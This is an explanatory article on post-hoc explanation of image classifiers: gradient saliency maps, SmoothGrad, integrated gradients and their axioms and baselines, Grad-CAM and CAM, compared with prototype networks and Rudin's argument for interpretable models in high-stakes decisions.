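# Gradient attribution and prototype networks as explanations of deep networks

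## What are the two ways to explain an image classifier's decision?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as a species of bird. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the class from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of learned numbers called weights. These networks output a class without an explanation for it.

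Researchers can explain an image classifier's decision in two ways. The first is a post-hoc explanation, which they compute after training for a network that wasn't designed to provide one. For images, this is usually a heatmap over the photograph. Gradient attribution, for example, derives the heatmap from the network's derivatives. The second is built-in interpretability, which a model has when its explanation consists of the steps it actually uses to decide. A prototype network has this property because it decides by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, so it is an alternative to post-hoc methods, including gradient attribution.

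### How a convolutional network reaches its answer

Most work on heatmaps began with convolutional networks. A standard one is ResNet-50. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained its family of networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

A colour photograph of an albatross standing on grass, 224 by 224 pixels, has three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 for each colour. The network lays a filter over a patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, for instance an edge between light and dark. The network then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the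 whole photograph. The result is a feature map, a 112 by 112 grid of activations that shows where that filter's pattern occurs.

Later layers apply their filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so their patterns are combinations of simpler patterns. The network also shrinks the maps, partly by pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood of activations with a single value, such as the maximum. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 maps, each measuring 7 by 7. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph, but because the filters are stacked, its value also depends on pixels well outside that square.

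Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined what the layers of an earlier network had learned. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, so a class score can depend on the background as well as on the object.

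At the end, ResNet-50 averages each of the 2,048 feature maps over its 49 cells and forms a weighted sum for every class:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_k^c \,\bar{A}_k$$

Here $S_c$ is the score, or logit, for class $c$; $\bar{A}_k$ is the average of feature map $k$; $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of that map for class $c$; and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities. The sum is easy to interpret, but it is hard to tell how the earlier layers compute the 2,048 averages from the pixels.

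### How a vision transformer reaches its answer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer from language processing to images. This vision transformer cuts the albatross photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, instead of sliding convolutional filters across it. A learned matrix turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds another learned vector to encode the patch's position. The network also puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every photograph.

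The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base model. Each layer mixes them by attention. From every token the network computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and the comparisons yield a set of weights that add up to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

$D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each token's output is the sum of all the values, weighted by that token's row of $A$. Every layer of the base model runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone, so the albatross's beak can affect the answer only through information that attention has moved into that token.

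A convolutional network combines neighbouring cells at each layer, so it combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers, whereas attention can combine any two patches in a single layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads drew on most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others attended mostly to nearby patches. By the last layer, a token that began as a patch showing a bird's beak may hold a lot of information about the grass. Transformers therefore aren't guaranteed to preserve the neighbourhood structure that some heatmap methods rely on.

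### Explaining afterwards, or deciding by explainable steps

Both architectures are differentiable functions from pixels to class scores. The gradient of a class score measures how much the score changes per small change in each input number. If raising the green value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the albatross score by about 0.002, the gradient at that value is about 0.2. Back-propagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes the gradient for all 150,528 input numbers in a single backward pass.

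*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, using the largest value across the three colour channels, and draws the results as an image. An attribution assigns each input feature (a pixel, a patch or a word) a number for its share in the output, and a saliency map is an attribution drawn over the image as a heatmap. A raw gradient may not measure a feature's share, since it measures sensitivity to small changes, and later methods try to fix this. Grad-CAM, a popular one, uses gradients at the feature maps instead of the pixels.

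All these methods are post hoc. ResNet-50 had already classified the albatross image before the gradient was computed, and its answer would have been the same without it. The gradient is an exact property of the network, computed from its weights, but the network doesn't use it to classify the image.

A prototype network produces its explanation first and uses it to compute the answer. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, compares patches of the photograph with prototypes, which are stored feature vectors from patches of training images, and adds up the similarities to get the class scores. Researchers usually test such models on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

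Prototype networks are only partly transparent, however. An ordinary deep network, the backbone, still turns the photograph into the features that the prototype network compares, so a match between a patch and a prototype does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on these models, lists this among the open problems.

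### Faithfulness and plausibility

Either kind of explanation can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two criteria that much of the literature had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a demanding version of faithfulness for saliency maps, in which a map should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

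Suppose the network gave the albatross photograph a high albatross score mainly because of the grass, since its training images showed many albatrosses on lawns. A heatmap that highlights the head and beak would be plausible but unfaithful. The faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, which would look like a mistake but be more useful, because it would reveal that the classifier may fail on an albatross at sea. Nobody can tell these cases apart by inspecting the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

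In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a variant that rewards the network when its Grad-CAM heatmap moves with the image under flips and crops. The variant made the heatmaps look better. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%, and the share of the heatmap's total intensity inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

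Tests of faithfulness gave no such clear result. The variant did slightly worse in a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the probability of the class. It did slightly better in an insertion test, which restores pixels in the same order, and a third measure did not change. The experiment shows that a heatmap can move closer to where a radiologist would look without a matching gain in faithfulness. This matters more in this dataset because earlier work had found that a classifier can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. The experiment does not prove that the new heatmaps were unfaithful, because the differences are small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and it used one dataset and one random seed.

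The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

### Should high-stakes decisions rest on explained black boxes?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than black box models that are explained afterward.

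Rudin's central argument is that an explanation, by which she means a separate, simpler model that imitates the black box, cannot be completely faithful to the original. If it were, it could replace the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust either model. Even an imitation that closely matches the original's outputs may reach them from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. In Rudin's view the conclusion does not follow, because COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

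This argument bears less directly on gradient attribution. A gradient is computed from the network itself, not from an imitation of it, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is wrong to claim that all post-hoc explanations come from a mechanism with no formal connection to the model. Rudin has a different objection to saliency maps, which is that they leave out too much. They show where in the image the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two look essentially the same, yet someone who saw only the first would probably have found it a good explanation.

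Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet on data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require the seller to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues say interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and for outputs that a person can check and correct afterwards. For photographs, where a short list of rules about pixels would explain nothing, they recommend networks that reason from cases, such as prototype networks.

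The opposing approach is to take the strongest model available and explain it as well as possible, partly for practical reasons. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that a black box for tabular data reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Predictors built only from the black box's explanations came close to the black box's performance, so its users kept the extra accuracy and lost little insight. For images, Elhadri and colleagues judge that prototype models are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods, and they list better predictive performance as a goal.

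Post-hoc explanations also have philosophical defences. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' accounts of their own judgements often fail to match the process that produced them, and that people rely on those accounts anyway. On this view, a doctor needs functional understanding, meaning some ability to predict how the classifier's output would change with the input and a sense of when to overrule the classifier. They cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the black box alone. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a related argument for using such explanations in science, which has always learned from simplified models that are strictly false. Oh adds the condition that researchers treat the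 explanation as an approximation and test what it suggests against the world.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions: whether an explanation is useful and whether it is faithful. The radiologists' result is evidence that saliency maps can be useful, but it does not show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, although the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works. A hospital that wants fewer missed lesions might reasonably accept such a tool, but a defendant who wants to know why the court refused bail could not. Rudin's argument is strongest in cases like the defendant's.

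Jacovi and Goldberg regard a model's inherent interpretability as a claim that needs proof like any other. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable in language processing, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, a prototype network that highlights an albatross's beak has to pass the same tests as a heatmap that highlights it.

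## What does the gradient of a class score show, and what do integrated gradients add?

For a linear classifier, the gradient is already a full explanation. If the class score is $S_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the gradient for the pixel value $x_i$ is its weight $w_i$, and the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what that pixel value added to the score. A deep network is not linear, but very close to any one photograph a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that function. Simonyan and colleagues justify their saliency map in this way. The plain gradient map for class $c$ is

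$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient measures only how sensitive the class score is to tiny changes in the photograph, so the map does not show how the score would differ if the albatross, or the grass beneath it, were missing.

### Why plain gradient maps are noisy

A plain gradient map usually shows a loose cluster of bright pixels around the object and many more scattered over the background. The network might really depend on those scattered pixels. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) propose instead that the derivative fluctuates sharply under changes to the image too small to see. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of the whole network jumps wherever one of its many ReLUs switches on or off, and nothing in ordinary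 training makes the derivatives vary smoothly.

To illustrate this, Smilkov and colleagues added a very faint noise pattern to a photograph in small steps and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives for red, green and blue changed considerably. If the gradient at one exact point is partly an accident, an average over nearby points should be more informative. SmoothGrad computes this average from $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

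$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye on 200 random images and found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients, so the result concerns how plausible the maps look. They offer their explanation of the noise as a conjecture, because averaging might sharpen the maps for some other reason.

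The way gradients are converted into colours also affects what a viewer sees. The gradient of the "ball" score tends to be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background. Smilkov and colleagues therefore got clearer maps for ImageNet photographs by using absolute values, which remove this difference in sign. They also capped the largest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

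Another variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel value:

$$G_i(x) = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear classifier, the product of the gradient and the pixel value is the pixel's exact contribution to the class score, which is the main argument for using it. The maps also look sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, because an edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. If black has the value zero, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always get zero attribution, however much the network relies on them.

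### Saturation

Gradients have a more basic problem, which averaging over slightly noisy copies does not solve. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Suppose the baseline, the reference input that stands for absence of information, is $x = 0$ and the actual input is $x = 2$. The output rises from $1 - 1 = 0$ at the baseline to $1 - 0 = 1$ at the input. The single feature is responsible for the whole rise, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise of 10% of the range, the standard deviation is 0.2, and a noisy copy would have to fall five standard deviations below the input to reach the part where the gradient is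 nonzero.

This is called saturation, and it can affect a real classifier too. Once the beak, wings and body of the albatross are all visible, the albatross score may have nearly levelled off. Changing the beak slightly then barely changes the score, even if the beak did much to raise it.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to collect gradients on the way from the baseline to the input, including the stretch where the output was still rising. Integrated gradients follow the straight line between the two. For a baseline $x'$, an input $x$ and a network output $F$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

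$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the photograph at $\alpha = 1$. With a black baseline, the images in between are darker versions of the photograph. The integral is the average gradient over these images, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the photograph.

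In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a few points. For the one-ReLU network, divide the line from 0 to 2 into four equal steps and take the gradient at the midpoint of each:

| Midpoint $x$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $f$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

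The match is no coincidence. Let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the network's output at each point of the line. By the chain rule, the slope of $h$ is the sum of all the gradients, each multiplied by the distance its feature travels:

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $h'$ from 0 to 1 is $h(1) - h(0)$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the attributions, so

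$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. If the albatross score is 12 for the photograph and 0 for the black image, the pixel attributions add up to 12.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) stated the proof's condition too loosely, requiring only that the output be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the fundamental theorem can fail under those assumptions. They prove completeness for functions that have bounded steepness and are differentiable at almost every point of the line itself. Common networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever the two inputs are equal, so its partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and integrated gradients are undefined.

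### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by axioms, meaning properties that any attribution should have, because they did not trust the available tests. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels, for example, creates unnatural images, and the class score may fall merely because the network never saw such images in training. When a heatmap looks wrong, it is also hard to say whether the network or the heatmap method is at fault. The main axioms are:

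- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal structure.
- Linearity: if a network's output is $aF + bG$, its attributions are $a$ times those of $F$ plus $b$ times those of $G$.
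- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Plain gradients satisfy implementation invariance but not sensitivity, as the one-ReLU network shows. Two other post-hoc methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid the flat region by passing finite differences instead of derivatives back through the layers. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so their results can depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that compute the same function, and each method gives the two networks different attributions.

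Integrated gradients satisfy all four axioms. They are implementation invariant because they depend only on the function's derivatives, and linear because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. They satisfy sensitivity because they are complete and give zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so if only one feature changed, it gets the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone does not guarantee sensitivity for every attribution method.

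Sundararajan and colleagues also used integrated gradients to find a flaw in the architecture of a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### The same output, divided differently

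The axioms do not settle every case. One example is $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. The points on the straight line from the baseline to the input are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller and the output equals $x_1$. The gradient along the line is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so integrated gradients assign 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

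The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives a different attribution. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over all orders. If $x_1$ goes first, the input becomes $(1, 0)$ and the output stays at 0, so $x_2$ gets the full 1. If $x_2$ goes first, the input becomes $(0, 3)$ and the output stays at 0, so $x_1$ gets the full 1. On average, each feature gets one half.

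Both answers are complete and defensible. Integrated gradients credit the feature that limited the output throughout, while Shapley values reflect the fact that neither feature has any effect alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective. Their objections to Shapley values are practical. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be switched in 10,000! orders, so users must estimate the values, and the half-switched images may resemble nothing in the training data.

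### Are integrated gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients are, in a sense, the only correct choice. Path methods integrate gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, which can be straight or curved. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only these methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, which gives zero to any feature the output does not depend on. Among path methods, they claimed, only the straight line preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with equal input values and equal baseline values always get equal attributions.

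Both claims are false as stated. Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. They constructed a symmetry-preserving path that is straight in those cases and bends in all others. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

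Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the claim about path methods, which Sundararajan and colleagues had taken from an economics theorem about sharing a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this admits paths that the theorem excludes. Suppose $F = x_1 x_2$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(0.5, 1)$. A path may raise $x_1$ to 1, then raise $x_2$ to 1, and finally lower $x_1$ to 0.5. It assigns 1 to $x_2$ and −0.5 to $x_1$. These add up to the correct 0.5, but $x_1$'s attribution is negative even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output. No path that moves each feature in only one direction can produce this result, nor can any average of such paths.

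The repair is to add further axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues added non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when no feature lowers the output on its way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, this leaves only methods that average over paths on which no feature reverses direction, a family that includes both integrated gradients and Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then singled out the straight line by adding affine scale invariance, under which a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. If the input differs from the baseline in every feature, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones, so the path must have the same shape for every such pair. Every feature then goes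 from zero to one, and symmetry forces the path to be a straight line.

Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterisations of integrated gradients starts from products of powers. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, in proportion to its exponent, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Someone who finds the first division fairer has a reason to use integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Their theorems also take the baseline as given, though in practice changing it can alter the heatmap a great deal.

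### Choosing the baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the effect of the baseline with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assign one half to each feature. From $(1, 0)$, they assign 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ has changed. The function, the input and the total attribution are the same in both cases, but the individual attributions differ because each explains the output relative to a different baseline.

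For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a class score near zero, and they use a black image. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is then zero for every black pixel. As Lundstrom and colleagues observe, even if a network recognises a blackbird by its plumage, the heatmap will give the blackest plumage zero attribution. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. If the attributions from the two baselines are averaged, no colour automatically gets zero, but a black pixel still gets its attribution only from the run with the white baseline.

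*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines how other baselines make different assumptions about what a missing pixel is. Expected Gradients draws many baselines from the training images and averages the results, so the attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baselines' average score. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), this method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. The method in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) needs no separate baseline, because its path starts from a blurred version of the photograph and gradually removes the blur.

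No baseline is best for every kind of image. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured how well heatmaps matched regions that people had marked, using an AUC that counts the pixels inside those regions as positives. Switching from a black baseline to two random baselines raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet photographs, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retina scans from a test for diabetic eye disease.

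### Too few steps, and flat stretches of the path

Completeness holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step instead of the midpoint. For the one-ReLU network, five such steps give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and an attribution of 0.8, so a fifth of the output is missing. With 25 steps the attribution is 0.96. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. To check the approximation, one can add up the attributions, compare the total with the difference between the two scores, and use more steps if they don't match.

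Flat stretches of the path add noise to integrated gradients, and using more steps does not remove it. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, examined 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In Inception-v3, a convolutional network, the class score completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path on average. The rest of the path added little to the score, but its absolute attributions were about 2.5 times as large as those from the steep part. For ResNet-50 the ratio was 1.8.

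Background pixels can gain or lose attribution along the flat stretch of the path without violating completeness, which constrains only the total. If one pixel gains 5 and another loses 5, the total is unchanged, but both show up in the heatmap. So integrated gradients include the informative part of the path, as intended, but also a long uninformative part.

Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which stops the path once the score has completed 90% of its rise. They tested it by removing the highest-ranked pixels in one run and the lowest-ranked in another, then measuring the area between the two score curves, where a larger area is better. On Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the steep part alone, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the flat part. The steep part also had the largest area on ResNet-50 and a third network. These results are only limited evidence of faithfulness, because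 the test blanked pixels with the same value that served as the baseline. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the score along the path before trusting the heatmap. Whether $F$ is the class score or the probability also matters, because the derivative of the probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain and can mute the noise from the flat stretch.

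### Paths that depend on the network

Integrated gradients uses the same straight path for every network, while Guided Integrated Gradients, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, builds its path step by step from the network's gradients. At each step it computes the gradient for all pixels that have not yet reached their final value, selects the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those towards the photograph. This is meant to avoid accumulating large gradients that are unrelated to the class. The result is still complete, since the fundamental theorem also applies to curved paths. Linearity is no longer guaranteed, because the path for the sum of two networks may differ from the path for either network alone.

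The path can move far from the straight line and pass through images unlike any in the training data. Anchors limit this by forcing the path back to the line at a set number of points. The table shows agreement with human markings. The results use black baselines, and those for ImageNet use an Inception network.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
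| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.837 |

The edge detector does not use the network, yet on ImageNet it scores within 0.05 of integrated gradients. Scores based on human markings mostly measure whether a heatmap covers the object, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore also ran a test without human markings. They revealed only the highlighted regions and recorded how soon the network recovered its answer. The guided version with 20 anchors scored 0.546 on the Inception network, against 0.499 for integrated gradients and 0.739 for Grad-CAM.

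In a further test, they computed attributions along paths that start at a photograph, pass through random points and return to the same photograph. Since the start and end are identical, every pixel should get an attribution of zero. The guided version had between a fifth and just over a quarter of the squared error of integrated gradients. This supports their explanation of the noise, though it doesn't show that the remaining attributions are right.

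*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the network to construct both the baseline and the path. It picks a reference image from another class, then changes the photograph in small steps, each in the direction that brings the network's internal features closest to those of the reference. The steps form the path, and the final image is the baseline. A pixel's attribution is the sum, over all steps, of the gradient of the class score times the pixel's change in that step. Each change is also proportional to a gradient, so the method multiplies two gradients, which explains its name. Pixels that do not help to separate the two classes barely change, so their attributions contain little noise. In one example, a black baseline gave attributions that missed the black parts of a Doberman and highlighted the white background, while the new baseline highlighted the dog's body.

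Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than earlier methods on ImageNet, handwritten digits and several other datasets. Their heatmap shows only why the network chose this class over the class of the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier warned against adversarial baselines, in which tiny, carefully designed changes alter the network's prediction, because artefacts of the baseline can then appear in the heatmap. Zhuo and Ge steer their baseline towards the features of a real image, which should reduce that risk, but they still make it by taking gradient steps on pixels.

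In their survey, Sarpong and Commey also mention paths defined by a generative model. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline and path with every heatmap.

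## How does Grad-CAM turn feature maps into a heatmap?

Integrated gradients trace the class score back to the pixels, whereas Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and combines that layer's feature maps into one coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*.

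### Class activation mapping

CAM works only for networks that, like ResNet-50, feed the averages of their feature maps directly into the output layer, a design called global average pooling. With the average over the $Z$ cells of each map $A^k$ written out, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Swapping the order of the two sums leaves the score unchanged:

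$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

$M_c(i,j)$ contains only activations from the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, so it is that cell's contribution to the score, apart from the constant factor $1/Z$. The grid of these values is the class activation map. Suppose the network had only two feature maps, one for hooked beaks with an albatross weight of 3 and one for tree bark with a weight of −1. A cell with activations of 2 and 1 would then get the value $3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5$. The average of $M_c$ over all cells equals $S_c - b_c$, so CAM satisfies a form of completeness over cells instead of pixels.

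CAM produces a heatmap by enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell represents the pixels at the same position, although its value also depends on pixels further away. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust" but roughly justified, because convolutions preserve local information.

The same image produces different maps for different classes. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

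Other networks need their final layers replaced before CAM can explain them. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, passes its last feature maps through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers with one more convolutional layer, global average pooling and a single output layer, then continued training on ImageNet. The top-1 error, the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG. For the older AlexNet, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

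### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid these changes by using gradients in place of the output weights. To explain an albatross score from VGG-16, Grad-CAM takes five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network, and keep the last convolutional feature maps and the albatross score before softmax. VGG-16 has 512 such maps, each 14 by 14.
2. Back-propagate from the score to these maps. This gives a gradient for every cell of every map.
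3. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative totals with zero:

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and draw them as colours.

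Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The score can be any differentiable output, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to networks for image captioning and visual question answering.

The ReLU in step 4 removes cells that count against the class, which often belong to another object in the photograph. Without it, Grad-CAM's error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, the ReLU also prevents the heatmap from showing evidence against the class. Rescaling in step 5 loses information too, because the strongest cell always gets the value 1, however weak the evidence.

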